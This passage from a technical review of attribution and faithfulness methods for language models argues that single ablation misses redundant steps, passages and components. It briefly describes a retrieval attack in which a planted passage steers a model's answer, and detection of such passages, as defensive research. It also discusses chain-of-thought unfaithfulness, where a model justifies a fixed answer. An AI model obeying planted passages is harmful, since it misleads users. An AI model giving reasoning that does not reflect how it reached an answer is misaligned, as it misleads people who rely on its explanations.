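Much of the work on language models is on context attribution, which divides credit among passages the model reads, such as search results, rather than steps it writes. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One passage gives the date, and another, planted by an attacker, tells the model to output the same date. Removing either one has little effect. Giving the model one passage at a time would identify both, but this method fails when an answer depends on combining passages, as when one says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that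 Bob is taller than Charlie. Shapley values can handle both cases.

To reduce computation, Wang, Zou and colleagues score large groups of passages first, keep the highest-scoring groups, split them and repeat until only single passages remain. Averaging can dilute the score of a passage that contributes only when certain others are present, so they average only the largest 20% or so of each passage's contributions. In the triangle chain, this would raise M's score from 0.17 to 0.83, but with five derivations it would raise each one's score from 0.033 to only 0.17. It could also inflate the scores of irrelevant passages whose contributions vary by chance. The full method identified 89% of the malicious passages that one kind of attack had planted in a set of questions.

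Other researchers have focused on speeding up single ablation. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) made it more than 300 times faster by reusing computations, substituting a smaller model from the same family, and scoring paragraphs before sentences. The last shortcut assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately. The two quantities had a correlation of 0.97 on questions from the HotpotQA dataset, which suggests that sentences within a paragraph rarely duplicated one another. But if two paragraphs contain the same fact, both can score near zero, and the search may discard both before scoring their sentences.

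Measuring every token's effect directly takes one run per token. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) introduces an algorithm that estimates all these effects with a number of evaluations that depends on the required accuracy but not on the length of the prompt. The algorithm gradually masks attention to tokens and uses the resulting derivatives to predict the effect of removing them completely. Its guarantee requires the higher-order derivatives to shrink quickly, and the experiments used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

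Duplicates still score near zero, no matter how accurate the estimates are. The algorithm refines an earlier method that could estimate the effect of removing any set of training examples. Adapting that earlier method to prompts might reduce the compute needed for joint ablation, which would help more with redundancy than faster single ablation does.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the problem on long documents in which a fact often appears both in a chart and in the text. For facts that appeared in more than one place, they covered the location that human annotators had marked as the source. Across four models, 76 to 94% of previously correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every known copy, only 20 to 53% did.

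They also tried ContextCite, which removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the results. When a copy was present, the marked passage scored about a third as much as the source of a fact that appeared only once. All the copies together scored about as much as a single source normally would, so ContextCite measured the fact's importance but divided it among the copies.

This makes it attractive to group passages by meaning. Yuan and colleagues had a model look for other passages that stated the same fact, then covered them all together. For three models, this reduced surviving answers 78% as much as covering every annotated copy did. The search still missed many copies across the full documents, and each model's result is based on fewer than 30 questions.

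### Duplicated agents

Jiang and colleagues studied credit in systems where several language models, called agents, work on the same task. Three agents answered parts of 50 medical questions, and another model scored the combined answers against a list of criteria. Three agents form only seven non-empty combinations, so the researchers scored them all and calculated exact Shapley values. The agent ranking from single ablation had a Kendall's tau of 0.575 with the ranking from Shapley values. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

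They then supposed that every agent had an identical clone and added up the scores for each role. Single ablation's agreement fell from 0.575 to 0.000, and its average error rose from 15.1 to 21.2 points. This follows from the set-up, because removing any agent leaves its clone to do the same work. The results table repeats the other methods' scores from the original experiment, so it doesn't show how well they handle clones.

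The original experiment already contained some redundancy. In one case, exact Shapley values gave agents A, B and C 3, 11 and 0 points, while single ablation gave them 0, 8 and 0. Jiang and colleagues present this as a case where single ablation fails without redundancy. But if C contributed nothing in any combination, it follows that A alone would have earned 6 points, and that B would have earned those same points without A. Single ablation credited them to neither agent.

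The paper's own method avoids rerunning the agents. A language model reads one transcript, identifies which agents supported each part of the answer, and calculates Shapley values from that. Its agreement with the exact values was 0.814, but it recurrently missed substitutes, and the calculation can't share credit with an agent whose contribution the model missed. In one case, two agents had both identified a skin disease, and the method credited only the first.

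### AttriCoT: a regression on removed steps

Researchers were applying Shapley values to chains of thought by 2023. One early experiment replaced numbers in GPT-4's arithmetic with underscores and estimated how much each later number depended on each earlier one. It used Shapley values to account for redundancy. If a model uses the majority value among three copies of a number, changing one copy may not affect the result, but Shapley values still give each copy a third of the credit. *SalaMAnder* (2025) needs less computation because it groups tokens into mathematical expressions and samples combinations of those expressions.

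AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fits a linear model instead:

1. Split the question, the chain and the final answer into units, such as sentences or paragraphs.
2. Remove one unit at a time and run the model over the remaining text.
3. In each run, record the average log-probability per token of every remaining unit the model wrote.
4. For each such unit $t$, use least squares to fit

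$$\ell_t = \gamma_t + \sum_{i<t} w_{i,t}\,z_i,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the unit's average log-probability, $\gamma_t$ is a constant, and $z_i$ is 1 if the earlier unit $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The weight $w_{i,t}$ is the importance of unit $i$ to unit $t$. One run shows how a removal affects every later unit, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units.

The weights from a regression like this depend on which removals it includes. If it included every combination of earlier units once, the weights would be Banzhaf indices. With single removals only, and no penalty on large weights, the regression fits the data exactly and each unit's weight equals its single-ablation effect. For the triangle chain, with the answer's correctness as the output, that again gives R, M and K weights of 1, 0 and 0.

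Adding one run with both M and K removed changes the weights to 1.25, 0.5 and 0.5. The fit is no longer exact, because a linear model can't represent an OR. The extra run helps but also adds some error, since an idle line removed only by itself would get a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.

In the experiments, the standard version removed one unit at a time, and a second version added an equal number of removals of randomly chosen pairs. Both were scored by how far the log-probability of later text fell as the highest-ranked units were removed. On GSM8K chains from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the standard version scored 231.0 and the version with pairs 232.4, each with a standard error of about 2. On competition mathematics, adding pairs slightly lowered the score for two of the four models.

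The better version of Bogdan and colleagues' masking test scored 195.6 on the same GSM8K chains. Both methods removed one unit at a time, so AttriCoT's advantage there can't come from handling redundancy. It more likely comes from measuring the log-probability of the original text, which the evaluation also tracks.

The small gain from pairs has several possible explanations. A text of 50 units has 1,225 pairs, so 50 random ones cover about 4% of them and will probably miss any particular pair of substitutes. A result that appears three times would survive the removal of any two copies. The linear model blurs any interactions the pairs do reveal. These chains may also have contained few interchangeable units. Removing pairs that state the same result would be a better test than removing random pairs.

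### The cost of sampling orders

An exact Shapley value needs the output for all $2^n$ combinations. The usual alternative is to shuffle the parts, add them one by one, record each change, and repeat for $q$ random orders, which takes about $qn$ evaluations. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, a bound from Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every estimate is within

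$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{q}}$$

of the true value. For ten parts and 95% confidence, 50 orders guarantee an error below only 0.49. Getting it below 0.05 takes about 4,800 orders, or 48,000 evaluations, when testing all 1,024 combinations would give the exact answer.

Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case. In the triangle chain, estimating M's value of 0.167 from 50 random orders gives a standard error of about 0.05. But sampling works worst for highly redundant parts, since each one matters in few orders. With ten derivations and 50 random orders, any particular derivation has a 63% chance of scoring exactly zero.

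Chen, Hou and colleagues use 50 orders for about ten sentences, and reduce computation further by evaluating a small network trained to recognise useful sentences instead of the language model. The scores reflect that network's output and may not match what the language model relied on.

Starting with large blocks can also save work if few parts matter. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* to find out why a game-playing program did worse in its real environment than in a simulated one. In a game of Pong with about 1,860 time steps, the screen went blank 15 times and the program's score fell from 21 to 15. After 11 rounds of halving the game and dropping the parts with little credit, they traced the loss to two of the blank frames. Interchangeable causes in different blocks would be harder to find this way because each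 block would get only part of the credit.

### Partial chains and the order of the text

Most combinations in a Shapley calculation are texts that the model would never write. For a 50-step chain, they include a single line from the middle and a conclusion missing half its premises. The model's responses to such fragments may reveal little about how it handles the whole chain, yet these responses count towards every score. The problem is milder for search results, where almost any selection of passages is a plausible prompt.

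Written reasoning also has a fixed order, while the Shapley value weights every order of adding the parts equally. Using only the written order would give M all the credit and R and K none, much as the True-Thinking Score gives more credit to the first derivation. This shows when the answer became available but hides the redundancy again.

Another difficulty is that removing a step might have changed everything the model wrote afterward. Jiang and colleagues make this objection to removing agents, since the same set of agents can produce different results depending on who reads whose work. Li, Lee and colleagues address it by simulating the rest of the game again after a change alters its course. The equivalent for a chain of thought is to have the model rewrite the later steps, but it may then restate the removed step.

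### Equal credit for a cause and its backup

If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's reaches it, each throw still gets a Shapley value of 1/2, because the calculation uses only the fact that either throw is enough. Similarly, K gets 1/6 even if the model copied the 13 from M and never read K.

Grouping the copies doesn't show which one the model used. Yuan and colleagues point out that if two regions of a document state the same fact, covering either or both cannot show which one the model read. Equal shares are a reasonable way to rank parts for further study, but finding out which derivation supplied the 13 still requires changing the number in each line separately.

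## Checking attributions against known causes

One method might give R, M and K scores of 1, 0 and 0, while another gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. For a three-line chain, a researcher can check both against the full table of removals. Nobody has such a table for a real model, so researchers usually check an attribution with further ablations, which can miss the same causes the first ones missed.

### Removing or keeping the top-ranked parts

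The usual check is a perturbation curve, which *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* used to score AttriCoT. It plots how far the log-probability of later text falls as the researcher removes more of the highest-ranked units, up to the top 20%. Attributions with a larger area under the curve score better. The reverse check keeps only the top-ranked units and removes the rest.

The table applies both checks to the triangle chain plus the idle line N.

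| Ranking | Answer after removing the top 1, 2, 3 | Answer with only the top 1, 2, 3 kept |
|---|---|---|
| R, M, K, N | Wrong, wrong, wrong | Wrong, right, right |
| R, N, M, K | Wrong, wrong, wrong | Wrong, wrong, right |
| M, K, R, N | Right, wrong, wrong | Wrong, wrong, right |

Any ranking that starts with R gets a perfect removal curve, even if it puts N above both derivations. Removing R makes the answer wrong, so the order of the other lines makes no difference. Single ablation wrongly gives M, K and N the same score of zero, but this error doesn't affect the curve. Keeping only the top-ranked lines does show that N is a worse second choice than M.

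Some attributions name a set of important parts instead of ranking them. Researchers check that removing the set causes a large loss (comprehensiveness) and that keeping only the set causes a small one (sufficiency). Single ablation credits only R, which passes the comprehensiveness test but fails the sufficiency test because R alone doesn't give the answer. This failure shows that the attribution is incomplete. However, R and M together pass both tests, even though K is still missing.

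### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for circuits. A faithful circuit performs the task as well as the whole model, a complete one contains every part the model uses for the task, and a minimal one contains no irrelevant parts. To test completeness, they remove the same parts from the circuit and from the model and check that the two still behave alike. This test can find K:

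| Credited set | Loss when removed | Loss when only this set is kept | Matches the full chain after both lose M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 | No |
| R, M | 1 | 0 | No |
| R, M, K | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Without M, the full chain still gives the right answer through K, but the set containing only R and M fails.

Strictly, a circuit is complete only if it and the full model still perform alike after the researcher removes any subset of the circuit's parts from both. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads and so about 67 million possible subsets, of which researchers can test only a sample. Some later studies instead remove the whole circuit from the model and check that performance collapses. Chen and colleagues use this test and deduce that the smallest set that passes must include every member of an OR combination but only one member of each AND combination. This need not hold when the answer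 also requires another part. In the triangle chain, R alone passes as complete because removing it is enough to make performance collapse.

Minimality can conflict with completeness. If a researcher removes one line at a time from the complete set, M and K both look irrelevant. A fair test would also check each one after removing the other.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, measure faithfulness as

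$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and "nothing" means the model with every component ablated. They calculate $f$ for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, then measure the average distance from 1. This avoids choosing one arbitrary circuit size. In the triangle chain, $f$ is 0 for R, 1 for R and M, and still 1 after adding K, so the measure gives no credit for finding the substitute.

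### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers disable the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or connections, which replacement value to use, which token positions to change, whether to damage a working run or repair a broken one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads.

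Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their copying circuits in two ways. The first test kept only the connections that the search had selected. The second kept every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection, and accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher. A circuit can therefore appear sufficient because the test kept routes outside the circuit, possibly including backups.

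A search can also score well just because it uses the same kind of ablation as the evaluation. Mueller and colleagues ran attribution patching on GPT-2 small for the Mary-and-John task, using three replacement values, and evaluated all the circuits by replacing activations with those from a paired prompt. They ran the same searches on a small network whose true circuit they knew.

| Replacement value used in the search | Average distance from perfect faithfulness, GPT-2 (lower is better) | AUC for finding the known circuit (higher is better) |
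|---|---|---|
| Activation from a paired prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mean activation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Value trained to do the least harm | 0.30 | 0.77 |

Using the paired prompt looks about ten times better on GPT-2, but it is slightly worse than the alternatives on the network with the known circuit. The two networks differ, but the reversal suggests that much of the advantage on GPT-2 comes from matching the search to the evaluation. Mueller and colleagues also expected this matching to help.

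### Networks with a known circuit

The network in the last column follows a method from *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), which presents 86 small transformers, each trained to have one known circuit. Most started as short programs that a tool called Tracr converts into transformers. Tracr's transformers are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero, so Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary-looking networks to copy their behaviour. During training, they swapped activations between inputs. Swapping a circuit component's activation had to change the output as the same swap would in the program, and swapping one outside the circuit had to leave it unchanged.

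This gives reliable labels for single causes, but the training discourages redundancy, because a backup that compensated for changes to a circuit component would keep the output from changing as predicted. The labels could also miss some redundant components. Gupta and colleagues' penalty covers one component outside the circuit at a time, so two outside components that compensate for each other could escape it. Even when the circuit is known, the measured effects depend on the type of ablation. With mean ablation, only circuit components affected the output, but with zero ablation some others did too.

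In Mueller and colleagues' test on known circuits, measuring each connection's effect exactly by single ablation did worse than random scoring. It gave an AUC of 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores, 0.74 for a method that considers many connections at once, and 0.81 for the best gradient method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the exact method is slow, or that the effects of removing connections one at a time poorly predict the effect of removing many together. Redundancy alone does not easily explain the result, because the AUC would be about 0.5 if redundancy hid every connection equally.

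*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends the benchmark and labels the roles of 163 components in 84 circuits. The AI agent under test receives the circuit and has to explain what each component does, so this extension can't show whether a method would have missed a component.

Chen and colleagues come closer to a test for redundancy. They built a one-layer transformer with AND, OR and additive combinations in known places, and used it to confirm which search methods recover each kind. A network this small can show whether a method's logic is sound, but not how well the method works when many components respond to an ablation.

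Redundancy can also develop during training without anyone planting it. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) trained ten small transformers to sort. Ablating certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. The first figure seems to be an average over components, so adding up the individual effects could explain part of the gap. It cannot explain the result in one network, where single ablations slightly raised accuracy on average but ablating the components together reduced it from 73% to zero. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), a model without certain heads still handled 1,256 of 1,280 listed prompts through a route that already existed. Researchers could use networks like these to test whether an attribution method finds substitutes, although they would have to identify the substitutes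 by joint ablation because the networks were not designed to contain them.

### Planting the reason for an answer

Researchers can try to change the reason for a large language model's answer, although they can't write a circuit into its reasoning. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edit a model to make two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one version should say no because it has learned that she is a researcher, and the other because it has learned that she is a lawyer. For the first version, a good faithfulness metric should score the explanation that mentions a researcher higher than the one that mentions a lawyer, which random scoring would do half the time.

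They tested seven metrics, including Lanham and colleagues' four tests, on two models and four tasks. They made most of the edits by putting the new facts in the prompt. On fact-checking, truncation scored the right explanation higher in 75% of cases for Qwen-2.5-7B but only 42% for Gemma-2-9B. Replacing the chain with dots gave 82% and 28%, respectively. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, at 51 to 61% across all eight combinations of model and task, but only five of those results were statistically distinguishable from chance. No metric was reliably better than chance on questions that needed several reasoning steps.

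Metrics that recorded only whether the answer changed did much worse than those that used probabilities. For Qwen on fact-checking, the yes-or-no version of truncation scored 3%, while the version that used probabilities scored 75%. If truncating neither explanation changed the answer, the two tied, and a tie counted as a failure. The yes-or-no version therefore didn't necessarily rank the wrong explanation higher in the other 97% of cases.

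Zaman and Srivastava also checked whether the edits had planted the intended reasons, by testing whether the matching explanation was easier for each edited model to predict than the other one. It nearly always was on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies. Failed edits may therefore partly explain the metrics' poor results on analogies.

The analogy task also shows that this kind of benchmark has a clear right answer only when the redundancy is removed. A model can complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with "France" because both cities are capitals or just because each is a city in its country. In a model that knows both facts, neither explanation is clearly unfaithful. The comparison works only in a model that no longer accepts Paris as the capital, because only the second route is left.

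### Agreement with human labels

Another approach is to ask people which chains look faithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used a benchmark with human labels for 1,304 chains from four models. One of its metrics deletes each step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability. A higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful chain.

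The metric tended to do the opposite, with an AUC of 0.349, well below chance, on the 633 chains with complete data. A language model that read the question and the chain did much better across the full set of labelled chains.

| Chains | Step-deletion metric, AUC | Language model as judge, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.349 | 0.782 |
| Correct answers | 0.333 | 0.830 |
| Wrong answers | 0.470 | 0.679 |

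Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that solved a problem can derive the answer again after a step is removed, whereas one that made up a justification for a fixed answer depends on the exact text. Redundant written steps would also lower the metric, as adding K does in the triangle chain, even if the model still needs its reasoning. To distinguish recomputation from reliance on redundant steps, researchers would have to delete those steps together, which this metric does not do.

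The human annotators read the text but could not see the computation, so their labels do not directly record causes. They also probably knew which answers were right. In the version of the data that Angdembay and colleagues used, 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful had wrong answers, and calling every wrong answer unfaithful gave an AUC of 0.696. A judge that reads the same text may share the annotators' mistakes.

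Angdembay and colleagues therefore built a second test without human labels. They collected problems that a model first got wrong, then answered correctly after a hint that its chain never mentioned. The metric was again inverted (AUC 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen). But the faithful chains all came from problems the model had solved without a hint, so it could probably solve them again. They accept that the test supports their explanation more than it independently confirms the failure. The labels for individual problems are also uncertain, because Llama solved 59% of its hinted problems on one fresh attempt without the hint.

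### A benchmark with duplicate steps

None of these benchmarks tests whether an attribution method detects a deliberately duplicated reasoning step. The closest experiments are by Kang and colleagues, who used sums in which the chain states each partial result twice, and by Yuan and colleagues, who used documents in which people had marked every copy of a fact. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) measures how much an attribution changes as two input features become duplicates, but this is a measure of stability, so a method that assigned zero to every feature would get a perfect score.

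A simple benchmark could add one line to a chain whose steps are all necessary. The added line would be either a different derivation of an existing result or irrelevant text of the same length.

| Chain | Single-ablation score of M | Single-ablation score of the added line |
|---|---|---|
| R, M | 1 | – |
| R, M, N | 1 | 0 |
| R, M, K | 0 | 0 |

Single ablation fails the test because it gives K and N the same score, whereas a good method would distinguish them. The fall in M's score after adding K would confirm that K can take M's place. For the test to work, the problems should use invented facts that appear only in the chain, so that the model can't recompute a missing line from the question or memory.

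Inserting K makes a substitute available but does not determine whether the model uses it. Researchers could have more control over this in small models trained for the purpose. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic with different amounts of noise in the written reasoning. At low noise the models relied on the written intermediate step, but past a threshold, changing that step barely affected their answers. Adding a second copy of the task's single intermediate step and varying the noise in each copy might produce models that rely mainly on one copy, on the other, or on both.

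### Before calling a part unimportant

Until such a benchmark exists, a researcher who finds a score near zero could take these steps:

1. Decide whether "unimportant" means that the model did not use the part, did not need it (all that single ablation tests), or could not have used it as a substitute.
2. Run the same test on a part that is known to matter. For written steps, also test the question alone and remove later statements of the result.
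3. Repeat the ablation with another replacement value, and measure logits or probabilities as well as the top answer.
4. As in conditional co-ablation, remove the likely substitutes, then measure the effect of removing the part as well. For a written step, start with other lines that give the same result. For a component, start with those whose effects grow after its removal.
5. Keep only the parts that received credit. If the answer fails, the attribution has missed something. If it survives, remove some of the credited parts from both this set and the full model, and check that the two still agree.
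6. For written steps, insert a second derivation of a result that the model needs, and check whether the method still gives the original step credit.
7. Report which groups were removed together, what replaced them, and how large an effect the test could have detected. "No effect alone or with lines 4 and 9" is more informative than "unimportant", because it tells readers which substitutes nobody has ruled out.
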